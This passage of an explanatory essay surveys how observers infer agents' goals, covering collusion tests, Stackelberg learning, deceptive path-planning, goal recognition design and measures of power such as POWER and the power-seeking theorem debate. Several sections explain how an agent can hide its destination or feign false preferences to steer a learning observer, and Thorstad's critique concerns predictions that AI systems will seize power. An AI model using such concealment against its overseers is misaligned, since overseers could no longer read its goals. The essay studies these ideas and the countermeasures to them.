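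Kenneth Corts raised a more practical objection in 1999: θ can be badly wrong if the firms keep prices high through repeated dealings, which the equation leaves out. Suppose a cartel with a unit cost of 2 has agreed on a price of 6. When demand tilts, it could earn more at 8, but its members keep the price at 6 because they fear that renegotiating would break up the agreement. The price then stays the same when demand tilts, as it would under perfect competition. Bresnahan's test finds no collusion because it measures how prices respond to changes in demand.

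Many recent tests compare complete models of the market instead of estimating θ, as in *Testing Firm Conduct* (2023). Hong, Kim and Kim (2025) developed such a test for firms that compete by setting prices, in *An Instrumental Variables Approach to Testing Firm Conduct under a Bertrand-Nash Framework*. In simulated markets, where they knew which firms were colluding, the test detected collusion at least as well as existing methods. They also report that it worked when some of the analyst's assumptions were wrong. However, a real cartel may behave in ways that nobody has simulated. According to Matsumura and Otani, tests that compare models still depend on changes that tilt the demand curve.

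Bresnahan had already compared models in this way in *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (1987). He kept his assumptions about costs and demand fixed and changed only whether the car makers were assumed to be colluding. Collusion fitted the data better for 1954 and 1956, and competition did for 1955. The companies presumably wanted to make money in all three years, so the change in their conduct needn't mean that their goals had changed. The low prices of 1955 don't show that they had given up colluding for good, since cartel members sometimes start a price war to punish a member for cheating.

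## Can the observer learn more by intervening, and can the agent hide its goal?

An economist who suspects a cartel has to wait for something to tilt the demand curve, but an observer who is also a player can change its own behaviour and see how the other side responds. The other side may notice, and may then have a reason to respond misleadingly.

### Choosing what to test

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) first commits to a policy, which may involve chance, and the other (the follower) sees the policy and responds to it. For example, rangers commit to a pattern of patrols, and poachers who have watched them decide where to hunt. The rangers can find out what the poachers are after by changing the pattern.

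If the leader never changes its policy, it may learn very little. Suppose the leader is a railway that wants a commuter to take the train. Every day it runs either a quiet train or one with music, and the commuter has to choose between train and car before finding out which train is running. Nina values a quiet train 0.5 more than the car and a train with music 0.5 less. Omar's preferences are the reverse. If the railway tosses a coin each morning, the train is on average as good as the car for both of them, so each takes it half the time. The railway couldn't learn whether the commuter is like Nina or like Omar, however long it watched.

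If Nina and Omar are both noisily rational with β equal to 2, a train that is always quiet would attract Nina on 73 per cent of days and Omar on only 27 per cent. Until the railway knows which kind of passenger it has, any mix of trains it runs will fall at least 23 percentage points short of the best possible result with one of them. It could find out by running quiet trains for a few months.

The example follows a proof in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026), which applies to any fixed policy, not just the coin. For every such policy, there are two followers who respond to it identically but whom the leader should treat differently. No method that observes only those responses can guarantee the leader a small loss more than half the time, even with unlimited data. The cause is the same averaging that made two café owners look alike when their rival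 never changed its habits.

### Learning only what the leader needs

The railway, as leader, only needs to know enough about its passengers' payoffs to choose a good policy. Bergerault and colleagues propose this as a standard, which they call strategic identifiability. To apply it, they find the policy that would be best if the inferred payoffs were right, and work out how much the leader loses by using that policy on the real follower. Freihaut and Ramponi had asked what a player could gain if the others carried on as before, but here the follower adjusts to whatever the leader does.

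Under this standard, the leader can ignore anything that never affects the follower's response. If the bar sets its concert dates first and cares only about its own takings, it doesn't need to know whether concerts help or harm the bakery, because the bakery opens early either way. So a leader can know everything it needs for its own decision without knowing whether the follower is a rival or a partner.

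Bergerault and colleagues make strong assumptions to learn this much efficiently. The follower's payoff must be a weighted sum of known features, such as the value of the animals in an area and how often rangers visit it, so that only the weights are unknown. The follower must also be noisily rational, with a known β, and must respond to each policy considering only the current one.

Their algorithm then repeats three steps:

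1. Find the weights that make the follower's responses so far most likely.
2. Use those weights to work out which policy would produce the most informative response.
3. Commit to that policy, record the response and start again.

A response is most informative when the follower is undecided between options that differ in a feature whose weight is still uncertain. With two options, the information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of choosing the first. A follower who is equally likely to choose either option therefore provides about 25 times as much information per response as one who chooses the same option 99 per cent of the time. The railway's coin toss made its passengers as undecided as possible, but the railway learned nothing from their responses because the difference between the trains had cancelled out. The algorithm accounts for both requirements.

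Bergerault and colleagues prove that the leader's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of responses, apart from logarithmic factors. To make the loss ten times smaller, the leader needs about a hundred times as many responses. They also prove that no method can shrink it faster in every game. In their hardest case, only one of the leader's *d* actions has any influence on the follower, and the influence is slight. The leader has to spread its tests over all *d* actions to find the one that works. With at least 32 actions and at least four times as many responses as actions, the average loss in the worst case is at least

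(1/44) × (the leader's largest payoff) × √(*d*/K)

With 50 actions and 5,000 responses, this is only about 0.2 per cent of the largest payoff. So the result limits how fast the loss can fall, but doesn't show that the loss must be large.

The algorithm's proof also requires an initial round of tests, whose length can grow exponentially with β and the size of the weights. This may matter less in practice, since leaving out these tests made little difference in the main experiment.

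### Patrols in Lobéké

That experiment simulated rangers and poachers in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a model based on recorded elephant movements. The park was a five-by-five grid with 23 accessible squares. The rangers chose among 23 patrol routes of ten steps each, and the poacher chose one of the 23 squares. The poacher's payoff was the value of the square, reduced by up to two thirds depending on how much of it the patrol covered. The learning program was given three features (value, coverage and their product) but not their weights.

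Bergerault and colleagues ran each method with 50 random seeds and compared results after up to 1,600 poacher choices. Some rival methods picked patrols at random, either once or every round. Others had the advantage of watching rangers who had already found an equilibrium or the best patrol policy. The new algorithm roughly matched or beat all of them. Its advantage was clearer when the rangers reused the inferred payoffs, without further observation, for ten new aims such as protecting particular squares. The researchers chose these aims from 500 candidates to be as varied as possible.

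However, the algorithm had only three weights to learn, and its assumptions about how the simulated poacher behaved were exactly right. Real poachers might realise that where they hunt this month determines where the rangers go next month.

### When pretending pays

Consider a follower who does realise this, in the following game. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | The follower answers Left | The follower answers Right |
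|---|---|---|
| The leader plays Top | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| The leader plays Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A truthful follower plays Left when the leader plays Top, and Right when the leader plays Bottom. After testing both, the leader settles on Top, where it gets 3 per round instead of 2 and the follower gets 1.

The follower prefers Bottom. If it always answers Right, Top seems to be worth nothing to the leader, so the leader settles on Bottom and the follower gets 2. Each time the leader tests Top, this pretence gets the follower 0 instead of 1. It loses nothing when the leader tests Bottom, because Right is then its honest answer.

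The follower therefore gains by pretending if the leader will play Bottom for more rounds afterwards than it spent testing Top. Suppose the leader tests Top five times and then plays Bottom for twenty rounds. A truthful follower gets 25 in total and a pretender gets 40. If only three rounds follow the tests, the truthful follower gets 8 and the pretender 6. An impatient follower has less reason to pretend. If it values each round at 0.9 times the one before, it should not pretend when it expects seven or more tests of Top in a row, even if the game then continues for ever.

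The leader can't expose the pretence by studying the answers more carefully, because a follower who always preferred Right would give the same ones. Once the leader has settled on Bottom, the follower no longer has to pretend. The leader wrongly assumed that the follower treats each round as if it were the last. Bergerault and colleagues make this assumption too, although they suggest using their method on poachers and cyber-attackers, who have good reason to mislead.

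### How far a follower can mislead

A pretender cannot push the leader's payoff below a certain level. In the game above, a leader who plays Top 40 per cent of the time gets 1.2 on average whether the follower answers Left or Right. This is the leader's maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself without knowing anything about the follower.

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that a follower can make a learning leader settle on any combination of policy and response that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. The follower does this by answering every other policy in the way that hurts the leader most, so that no alternative looks better. It can't push the leader below the maximin payoff, because the leader would do better to switch to the policy that guarantees it.

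Such crude answers might give the follower away. If Left is its best response to two different policies, Left must also be its best response to any random mixture of them, and a leader who finds an exception will know that some answers are false. Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can always avoid this risk by finding false payoffs that lead to the outcome it wants and answering every test consistently with them. A computer can find those payoffs quickly.

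The follower's gain can be very large. One of their examples can be retold as a bargain in which the leader proposes how to split €1. The follower can accept the offer or take a fallback worth 10 cents, in which case the leader gets nothing. A leader who knew the fallback's value would offer 10 cents. But if the follower refuses everything below 99 cents, it looks like someone with a fallback worth 99 cents, and a leader who learns from the refusals will offer 99.

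In security games, an attacker's interests are usually close to the opposite of the defender's, so the defender can end up gaining nothing from learning about the attacker. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) found that a manipulative attacker normally leaves the defender with a maximin strategy, which the defender could have worked out without ever observing the attacker.

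False signals don't always hurt the leader. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. An honest follower would always defect, so the leader would defect too. If the follower instead behaves as though it enjoyed mutual cooperation, the leader will commit to cooperating, and both will lose 1 instead of 2. The follower has to keep cooperating, although it could now avoid any loss by defecting, so the leader does as well as it would if the follower really enjoyed cooperation.

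A leader can also mislead a follower who is still learning. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the follower learns by trial and error which of its actions gives it the most reward. The leader first rewards one action until the follower favours it, then switches to a policy under which that action is good for the leader but no longer best for the follower. This provably beats honest commitment in some games, but not all.

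### Hiding a destination

A pretender who always answers Right shows the leader a false goal. An agent can also hide its real goal without showing a false one. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023) compares showing a false goal to a lie and hiding the real one to a lie of omission. Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina applied this distinction to routes in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017). *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) explains that Masters and Sardina assume a naive observer, who judges each possible destination by how well the route so far fits it and never suspects deception.

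In the plaza with the café to the north-east and the bakery equally far to the south-east, someone on the way to the café can go east twice and then north twice, or start with a misleading step south. With the same model of the walker as before, the observer's estimates are as follows:

| Route to the café | Probability of the café after each step | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| East, east, north, north | 50%, 50%, 75%, 90% | 0 |
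| South, east, east, north, north, north | 25%, 25%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% | 2 |

The first route hides the destination for half the journey without making the walk longer. The second makes the observer favour the wrong place for a while, but on both routes the café becomes the likelier destination when the walker leaves the square halfway between the two shops.

Masters and Sardina call this the last deceptive point, the last place on the route where the real destination doesn't look more likely than all the others. They judge a route by how close this point is to the destination and by how few of the route's steps are truthful. They also show that within a certain distance of the destination, deception is no longer worthwhile and the agent should head straight there. In the plaza, every square less than two steps from the café is closer to the café than to the bakery, so detours within that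 distance would achieve little.

Another way to measure how well a goal is hidden is the observer's uncertainty in bits, which *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023) calculates as

−Σ P(goal) × log₂ P(goal)

where the sum runs over the possible goals. An observer who gives the café a probability of 50 per cent has 1 bit of uncertainty, and one who gives it 25 per cent has only 0.81. By this measure, the step south hides the café less well than a step east, although it leaves the observer further from the truth. The measure is suitable for an agent who wants privacy, but not for one who wants the observer to guard the wrong place.

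Later researchers have mostly used the same two tactics, ambiguity and exaggeration. According to *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), studies have confirmed that routes that use these tactics can mislead people.

*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) considers an observer that learns over repeated journeys. If people on their way to the café often set off southwards, a step south becomes evidence for the café. But once walkers know that the observer reasons this way, those going to the café may do better to start north. Working out which strategies the two sides would settle on requires treating inference itself as a game. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues do this in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where one player knows more than the other. They calculate approximate equilibrium strategies for both players, and report that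 their approach did better than an existing multi-agent method in a simulated cyber-security problem.

### Redesigning the setting

An observer who controls the surroundings can make a goal harder to hide. Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas introduced this idea in 2014 as goal recognition design. They measure a setting by the largest number of steps an agent can take on a best route to its goal before an observer can tell which goal it has. The designer removes some available actions to reduce this number, preferably without making any of the best routes longer.

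In the plaza the number is two, because a walker can go east twice on a shortest route to either shop. Suppose we put a row of plants between the starting square and the square to its east. Every shortest route to the café then begins with a step north, and every shortest route to the bakery with a step south. Both walks still take four steps, but the first step shows which shop an efficient walker is going to.

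Even with the plants in place, a person going to the café can hide their destination by setting off southwards and turning back later. But hiding it now takes at least two extra steps, where before it took none. Most people wouldn't bother, so the observer would learn where ordinary walkers are going, but a burglar might accept the longer walk. Changing the environment also helps an observer learn about an agent acting alone, but in that case nobody is trying to defeat the purpose of the change.

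### Making honesty worthwhile

A leader can also discourage lying by testing more. In the game with Top and Bottom, the follower gains nothing by pretending if the leader commits to testing Top for at least as many rounds as will remain after the tests. If the follower honestly answers Left, these tests don't lower the leader's payoff, because the leader wants to play Top anyway. But if the follower really prefers Right, each test lowers the leader's payoff by 2. The follower must also know in advance how long the testing will last. Otherwise it may pretend in the hope that the leader will soon give up, and both will be worse off.

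The leader can also reduce what the follower gains by pretending. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the follower really prefers Right whatever happens. It could announce that it will play Top if it sees the follower answer Top with Left, and otherwise play Top and Bottom each half the time. A follower that only pretended to prefer Right would then average 1, no more than by being honest. Leaving aside the testing rounds, the leader would average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, compared with 1.8 if it always played Top and 2 if it always played Bottom.

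The poacher example in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* shows that an observer can get an agent to behave honestly by giving up even less. Rangers can patrol one of two areas, and a poacher hunts in one of them. Black-market prices change during the year between two equally likely sets, and only the poacher knows which set is current.

| Rangers patrol | Poacher hunts in | Rangers' payoff | Poacher's payoff, prices A | Poacher's payoff, prices B |
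|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

If the rangers knew the prices, they would patrol area 1 three quarters of the time under prices A and half the time under prices B. The poacher's average payoff would then be 0 in either area. Gan and colleagues assume that he hunts in the area the rangers prefer, which the rangers can ensure by changing their patrols slightly. The rangers' average payoff would be 0.5 under prices A and 0 under prices B, or 0.25 overall.

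But under prices A, the poacher can behave as he would under prices B. The rangers then patrol each area half the time, and he hunts in area 1 for an average payoff of 1. The rangers can no longer tell the two situations apart, and their average payoff falls to 0.

To prevent this, the rangers can commit to patrolling area 1 just over half the time whenever the poacher behaves as he would under prices B. A poacher who faces those prices will then hunt in area 2. A poacher who faces prices A but pretends to face B has to hunt there too, and loses a third of a unit on average. He now does better by being honest, and the rangers average 0.2475, almost as much as if they had known the prices all along.

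This solution works only if the poacher has to keep pretending. If he could stop as soon as the rangers had fixed their patrols, he would go back to area 1 and still get about 1. The rangers must therefore keep watching, and be able to change their patrols if his behaviour no longer fits the pretence.

Gan and colleagues prove that a leader can always remove the follower's incentive to lie by committing to the same policy whatever it learns, but the leader then gains nothing from the information. The best arrangement that keeps the follower honest is at least as good for the leader, and often better, but it can be hard to find. If there are many possible kinds of follower, no fast method can guarantee the leader much more than the payoff from this best arrangement divided by the number of kinds, unless P equals NP, contrary to a famous conjecture in computer science. The problem becomes manageable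 if there are only a few kinds, or if the leader may respond to each kind by drawing at random from several policies.

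## Can success and advantage be judged when goals are unknown?

A pacemaker who stays in front to the end has won the race, even if he only meant to help somebody else set a record. Winning depends on the rules, so anyone can check it without knowing what the runner wanted. It is harder to tell whether he succeeded, or whether being in front was an advantage to him. We could infer his goal and score the result against it, or look for judgements that are true whatever he wanted. We could also measure what he is able to do, or count survival as success.

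### Scoring the outcome against an inferred goal

*Measuring Optimization Power* turns a goal and an outcome into a score. We list the possible outcomes, rank them by the agent's goal, and count how many are at least as good as the one it got. If all of them were equally likely to begin with, then

optimisation power = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

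The score is measured in bits. Of eight ranked outcomes, the best scores 3 bits, the second best 2 and the worst 0. Each extra bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one the agent achieved.

If we rank the outcomes in the reverse of the agent's true order, the outcome that should score 3 bits scores 0. The error is smaller in the middle of the ranking, where the fourth-best outcome should score 1 bit but scores about 0.7. An agent that picks one of the eight outcomes at random scores about 1.1 bits on average, so one that repeatedly scores 0 is doing worse than chance. This suggests that it is avoiding what we thought it wanted.

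Because outcomes are rarely all equally likely, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with the probability of doing at least as well by default, for example if the agent had done nothing. If the default in chess is to play like a beginner, a win scores 1 bit against an opponent whom a beginner beats half the time, and about 10 bits against one whom a beginner beats once in a thousand games.

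It isn't obvious what the default should be. A reader of the post points out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. The same reader imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far higher, though both are equally easy to press. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* likewise wondered how this kind of intelligence differs from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. These are good objections to using the score as a measure of intelligence, but they matter less if we only want to know how well things turned out for the agent.

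A more serious problem is that we can make any agent look successful, even the twitching robot, by choosing its goal after seeing what it did. A long enough list of sensible goals can also mislead us. If an agent acts at random and we compare the outcome with a hundred unrelated goals, it will typically score about 7 bits on the goal that fits best, as if it had hit a target that chance hits less than once in a hundred tries.

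Another comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a ball that rolls down a hill and gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one. The comment notes that it would be circular to assign the large hole a higher utility because the ball usually ends up there, and then use that utility function to measure the ball's optimisation power.

As a remedy, *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes inferring the goal from some of the evidence and testing it on the rest. The random agent fails this test. Under the goal that gave it 7 bits on the old record, it will average only about 1.4 bits on new data, as any random agent does when there are many possible outcomes.

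Fresh data protects us against luck but not against a wrong assumption about the planner. If we decide Ben wants to hear his alarm and go back to sleep, he will get a perfect score every morning, even if he really wants to get up at six.

### Judgements that hold for every goal that fits

We can keep the whole feasible set of goals, rather than choosing one, and accept only the judgements that hold under every goal in it. In the first corridor, an agent walks from room A through B to C and stays there. This behaviour implies that C's reward is at least as large as B's, and that A's is at most 0.1 times B's plus 0.9 times C's.

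We can work out from this how well placed the agent is in each room. Its expected total reward is higher in C than in B by C's reward minus B's, and higher in B than in A by 0.1 times B's reward plus 0.9 times C's, minus A's. Neither difference can be negative. So if somebody carries the agent from B back to A, it hasn't gained, although we don't know whether it likes C or only dislikes A.

This conclusion assumes that rewards belong to rooms. If they can belong to steps between rooms, the agent may be either the C-seeker or the B-seeker, which behave identically. The C-seeker expects a reward of 9 when in A and 10 when in B. The B-seeker expects 9 when in A but nothing when in B, because it has already collected its reward. If two agents share one of these goals but we don't know which, we can't tell whether the one in A or the one in B has better prospects, even though the one in B is closer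 to C.

However, turning back at B instead of going on would leave either kind of agent 1.9 worse off, because shaping doesn't affect comparisons between paths from the same place. As long as the walk continues, we can therefore say that an agent has had a setback compared with what it could have done from the same place, but it is harder to say that it is better off in one place than another.

We can sometimes judge that one position is better than another without any evidence about the agent's goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an agent's position by the lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent can do at least as well in the first, whatever its goal. For example, a traveller with a pass for buses and trains is in this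 sense better placed than one with a pass for buses only.

The advantage may be worth nothing to a traveller who never needs a train. Tarsney shows that it is worth something to every agent that cares what happens, if the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction. Such an agent can then slightly improve any lottery in the smaller set by moving some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

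Tarsney applies this idea to survival and information. An agent that survives can still do nothing, so it can bring about roughly what would have happened without it, and usually many other outcomes. An agent that gets free information can ignore it and act as it would have without it. Money and energy fit the pattern less exactly, since they don't help with every goal.

But Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely have this form, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. His lotteries also hold everyone else's behaviour fixed. When others can respond, having more options may be a disadvantage. If two drivers are heading straight for each other and one visibly throws away his steering wheel, the other has to swerve, so the first driver gets what he wants because he can no longer steer.

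An agent that has all of its rival's options and more has a clear advantage if nobody else responds to the difference, because either agent could do at least as well with the larger set of options, whatever its goals. This doesn't mean that the agent with more options will achieve its goals more fully than the rival achieves its own.

### Averaging over goals

Usually neither agent's options include all of the other's. One solution is to average over many possible goals, as Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do for Markov decision processes. They think of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write their measure in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

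POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over R of [V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V*(*s*) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could expect from state *s* if its reward function were R. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each room in the corridor is equally likely to have any reward between 0 and 1, independently of the others. In C the agent can only stay where it is, so its POWER is the average of one random number, or 1/2. In B it can choose the better of two rooms, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. In A it can choose among all three rooms.

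| Room | POWER | Value to an agent that only wants to be in C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 8.1 |
| B | 0.67 | 9 |
| C | 0.50 | 10 |

The agent that heads straight for C loses POWER with every step and has the least when it reaches its goal. Similarly, people who spend their savings on the house they want are then less able to buy anything else. POWER can therefore measure advantage, but not success.

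The result depends on how likely we assume each goal is. If we are certain that the agent wants only to be in C, POWER is 0.9 in A and 1 in both B and C. Turner and colleagues point out that, under some such assumptions, even a state the agent can never leave has the highest possible POWER.

They avoid this problem by asking what happens when we relabel the states. If the agent's goal is to be in A or in B, the POWER of A is 1 and that of C is 0. C has more POWER than A only if the goal is to be in C, so A has more POWER for two of the three goals. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If one state's options contain a relabelled copy of another's, then whatever distribution of goals we start with, at least as many relabellings give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less.

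Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that this kind of counting depends on how we divide the world into states. Researchers often use a single state to represent a machine that has been switched off. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the machine does harmless things such as counting sheep. The machine can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the machine could do elsewhere, so most relabelled goals favour going there.

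The corridor has the same weakness. If we divided C into a hundred cubicles and let the agent move freely among them, the POWER of being there would rise from 0.5 to 0.99. To object that a sensible agent would see the cubicles as much the same, we would need to know what agents care about, and the count was supposed to work without that knowledge.

Thorstad mainly objects to using these theorems to predict that AI systems will seize power from people. He imagines someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values a decent person assigns to these four actions would rank another action above helping her, but that doesn't give us reason to expect a decent person to harm her. Similarly, people design AI systems with some care, so we can't treat a system's goals as randomly shuffled.

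This is a strong objection to the prediction but a weaker one to POWER as a measure of advantage, because an ability that someone never uses is still one that others may lack. Dreamland is a problem for both uses.

### Why power gives no complete ranking

Tarsney proves that no measure can rank every pair of positions without assuming anything about goals, if a higher rank is supposed to mean that an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose that position.

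A draw with four possible prizes can illustrate his proof. One kind of ticket lets the holder rule out one prize, leaving each of the other three with a one-in-three chance. Another kind lets the holder raise one prize's chance to one in two, leaving each of the others with a one-in-six chance.

| Holder | Value of striking out a prize | Value of raising a chance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one prize is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
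| Hard to please: one prize is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Someone who is easy to please wants the ticket that protects them from the one bad prize, while someone who is hard to please wants the ticket with a better chance of the one good prize. If we know nothing about the holder, we can't say which ticket they are more likely to want, because that depends on how common the two kinds of people are. Any ranking must either leave such pairs unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. POWER ranks the two tickets only because the analyst has already assumed how common each kind of goal is.

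Not knowing an agent's goals matters less when its power is extreme. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no position could be better, whatever the agent's goals. Near-absolute power would be nearly as good. Most rivals have far less power than this. If one firm has more cash and another has better engineers, each can do things the other can't, and which is stronger depends on what they want to do.

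An incomplete ranking can still guide someone who wants to help. A helper who doesn't know whether Ben wants to get up at six can't safely decide for him, but can perhaps make both options easy. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) similarly proposes that AI systems should try to increase an overall measure of human power, and cautiously suggests that this might be safer than having them pursue utility directly.

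### Power among several agents

In a game, what a player can achieve depends on what the others do. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos defines a player's POWER as the best payoff it could get against the strategies the others are following, averaged over the goals it might have. To calculate this, we need to know how the other players behave but not why, which suits an observer who sees only behaviour.

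Matching pennies illustrates this. Suppose, for simplicity, that we know what each player wants. The matcher gets 1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ, and the other player gets the opposite.

| What the players do | Matcher's POWER | Other player's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 |
| The matcher chooses at random, the other always shows heads | 1 | 0 |
| Both choose at random | 0 | 0 |

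When both players always show heads, each could win every round because the other is predictable, but only the matcher does. If the matcher starts to choose at random, its own POWER doesn't change, because the other player is still predictable. The other player's POWER falls to 0, because it can no longer predict the matcher's choices.

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Stavrianos proves that the sum of everyone's POWER is never less than that total, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium. Players who make mistakes leave opportunities for one another, so several of them can have the power to win at once. Once nobody makes mistakes, one player can gain power only if another loses it. This is in a sense obvious, as one reader thought, but it is easy to overlook opponents' mistakes when we ask how powerful a player is.

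Power isn't always scarce in this way. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them asked for something else, the others would defer. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* treats constant-sum games and games with identical payoffs as two extremes, and relates the scarcity of POWER to how far the players' goals agree.

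We may be able to estimate how powerful each agent is without knowing exactly what it wants. But to tell whether one agent's power is bad for another, we need to know how their goals are related, and their behaviour may not show whether they are rivals or partners.

### Do some goals give an advantage?

Two agents with the same resources may not compete equally well if one has a goal that is easier to pursue. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed this in 2019 in terms of the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, if an AI with its own goals could use some strategy to gain influence over the distant future, people with similar resources could use a matching strategy to gain about as much, and then use it for whatever they valued.

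The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then copy that strategy, because an extra mark never hurts. The proof doesn't work for Connect Four, where each disc opens the square above it, which may let the opponent win. Copying is safe only if whatever the copier has gained in the meantime can't become a disadvantage.

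The assumption is plausible when agents care only about the distant future and can save. Suppose two funds each start with €100 million and earn 5 per cent a year. Each exists to complete an enormous project in fifty years: one will build a library, and the other will plant a forest. Both should reinvest everything until then, so each will have about €1.15 billion, and their different goals give neither fund an advantage.

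Suppose a third fund wants to feed hungry people every year and spends two percentage points of its return on them. It grows by 3 per cent a year and has about €440 million after fifty years. It could have copied the other two, but only by letting people go hungry throughout. Threats can also favour some goals over others. Someone who doesn't care whether a shared warehouse burns down can convincingly threaten to set fire to it, while someone who needs the warehouse can't. Agents with scruples will also refuse to use some strategies that work.

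Christiano himself considered many ways the assumption could fail. It seems best to treat it as a starting point and ask in each case whether an agent's goal makes it use up resources early, limits its methods or gives others leverage over it. We therefore can't fully separate an agent's competitive strength from what it wants.

### Survival as success

The economist Armen Alchian suggested in 1950 that we could explain which firms succeed without knowing what their owners want. Firms that make a profit survive and those that keep losing money go out of business, whether they planned carefully, copied another firm or were lucky. A firm doesn't need to make the largest possible profit to survive, and in an uncertain world perhaps nobody knows how to.

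Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one of the roads has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where travellers will still be driving later, although none of them chose it for that reason. If the stations moved to another road, the travellers still driving would be on that road instead, as if they had responded to the change.

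Looking only at survivors can also lead to wrong inferences about goals. An observer who saw only the travellers still on the road might conclude that they had wanted to be near petrol stations and had planned well. Inverse planning would support this conclusion, because their route is very likely under that goal and unlikely under most others. To avoid the mistake, the observer would have to count the cars that had run out of petrol.

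Survival is an attractive standard because it is easy to observe, but the observer chooses it, and the agent may not share it. A charity that closes because it has wiped out the disease it was fighting has succeeded completely, even though it has not survived. It would have done better by Alchian's test if it had kept the disease going so that donations continued. The fund that feeds hungry people also looks like a failure beside the other two if we measure only growth, although it has been achieving its goal all along.

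Survival and growth can also conflict. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet any part of her money on a coin that comes up in her favour 60 per cent of the time, and a win pays as much as she staked. We can compare two ways of making ten bets.

| Stake on each bet | Average final wealth | Chance of having any money left |
|---|---|---|
| All her money | 6.2 times the starting amount | 0.6% |
| A fifth of her money | 1.5 times the starting amount | 100% |

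The bold gambler almost always ends up with nothing, but if she wins every bet, she ends up with 1,024 times what she started with. If she cares only about her average wealth, she is betting correctly even when she goes broke. But in a market with many such gamblers, most would soon go broke and leave mostly cautious ones behind, and an observer might wrongly conclude that everyone had wanted to be cautious.

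We can infer from survival which ways of behaving are likely to last in a given setting, which is often what we want to know about firms or species. Survival is evidence of an agent's success only if surviving is part of its goal or necessary for it.

### When the goals are known

Even if we knew two agents' goals exactly, we could not always tell which had done better. Suppose Ivy and Jonas each rank the same ten flats, and an agency gives them one each. Ivy gets her third choice, which she likes nearly as much as her first. Jonas gets his second choice, but he likes it much less than his first.

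| | Ivy | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the flat out of ten | Third | Second |
| Optimisation power, if all flats were equally likely | 1.7 bits | 2.3 bits |
| How far the flat is from the worst to the best | 95% of the way | 40% of the way |

Jonas did better than Ivy by rank but worse by range. Neither measure is wrong about either of them. The results differ because there is no common scale for comparing what the flats are worth to two different people.

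Utility functions don't supply such a scale, because their units and zero point are arbitrary. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains, only the ratios of differences in utility are meaningful. The 40 per cent is one of these ratios, so it is meaningful for Jonas. But to compare it with Ivy's 95 per cent, we must assume that the difference between the best and the worst flat matters equally to both. That would be false if, for example, Ivy's worst flat were only a little noisy and Jonas's would make him ill.

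Both measures also depend on flats that nobody got. Suppose the agency adds one that Jonas finds unbearable, which falls below his previous worst by nine times the old gap between his worst and his best. His own flat is now 94 per cent of the way from the worst to the best, though the flat itself hasn't changed. Suppose instead that the agency adds three flats almost identical to Jonas's favourite, all of which Ivy likes less than her own. His flat is now fifth out of thirteen and scores 1.4 bits, while hers is still third and scores 2.1, so Ivy has now done better by rank.

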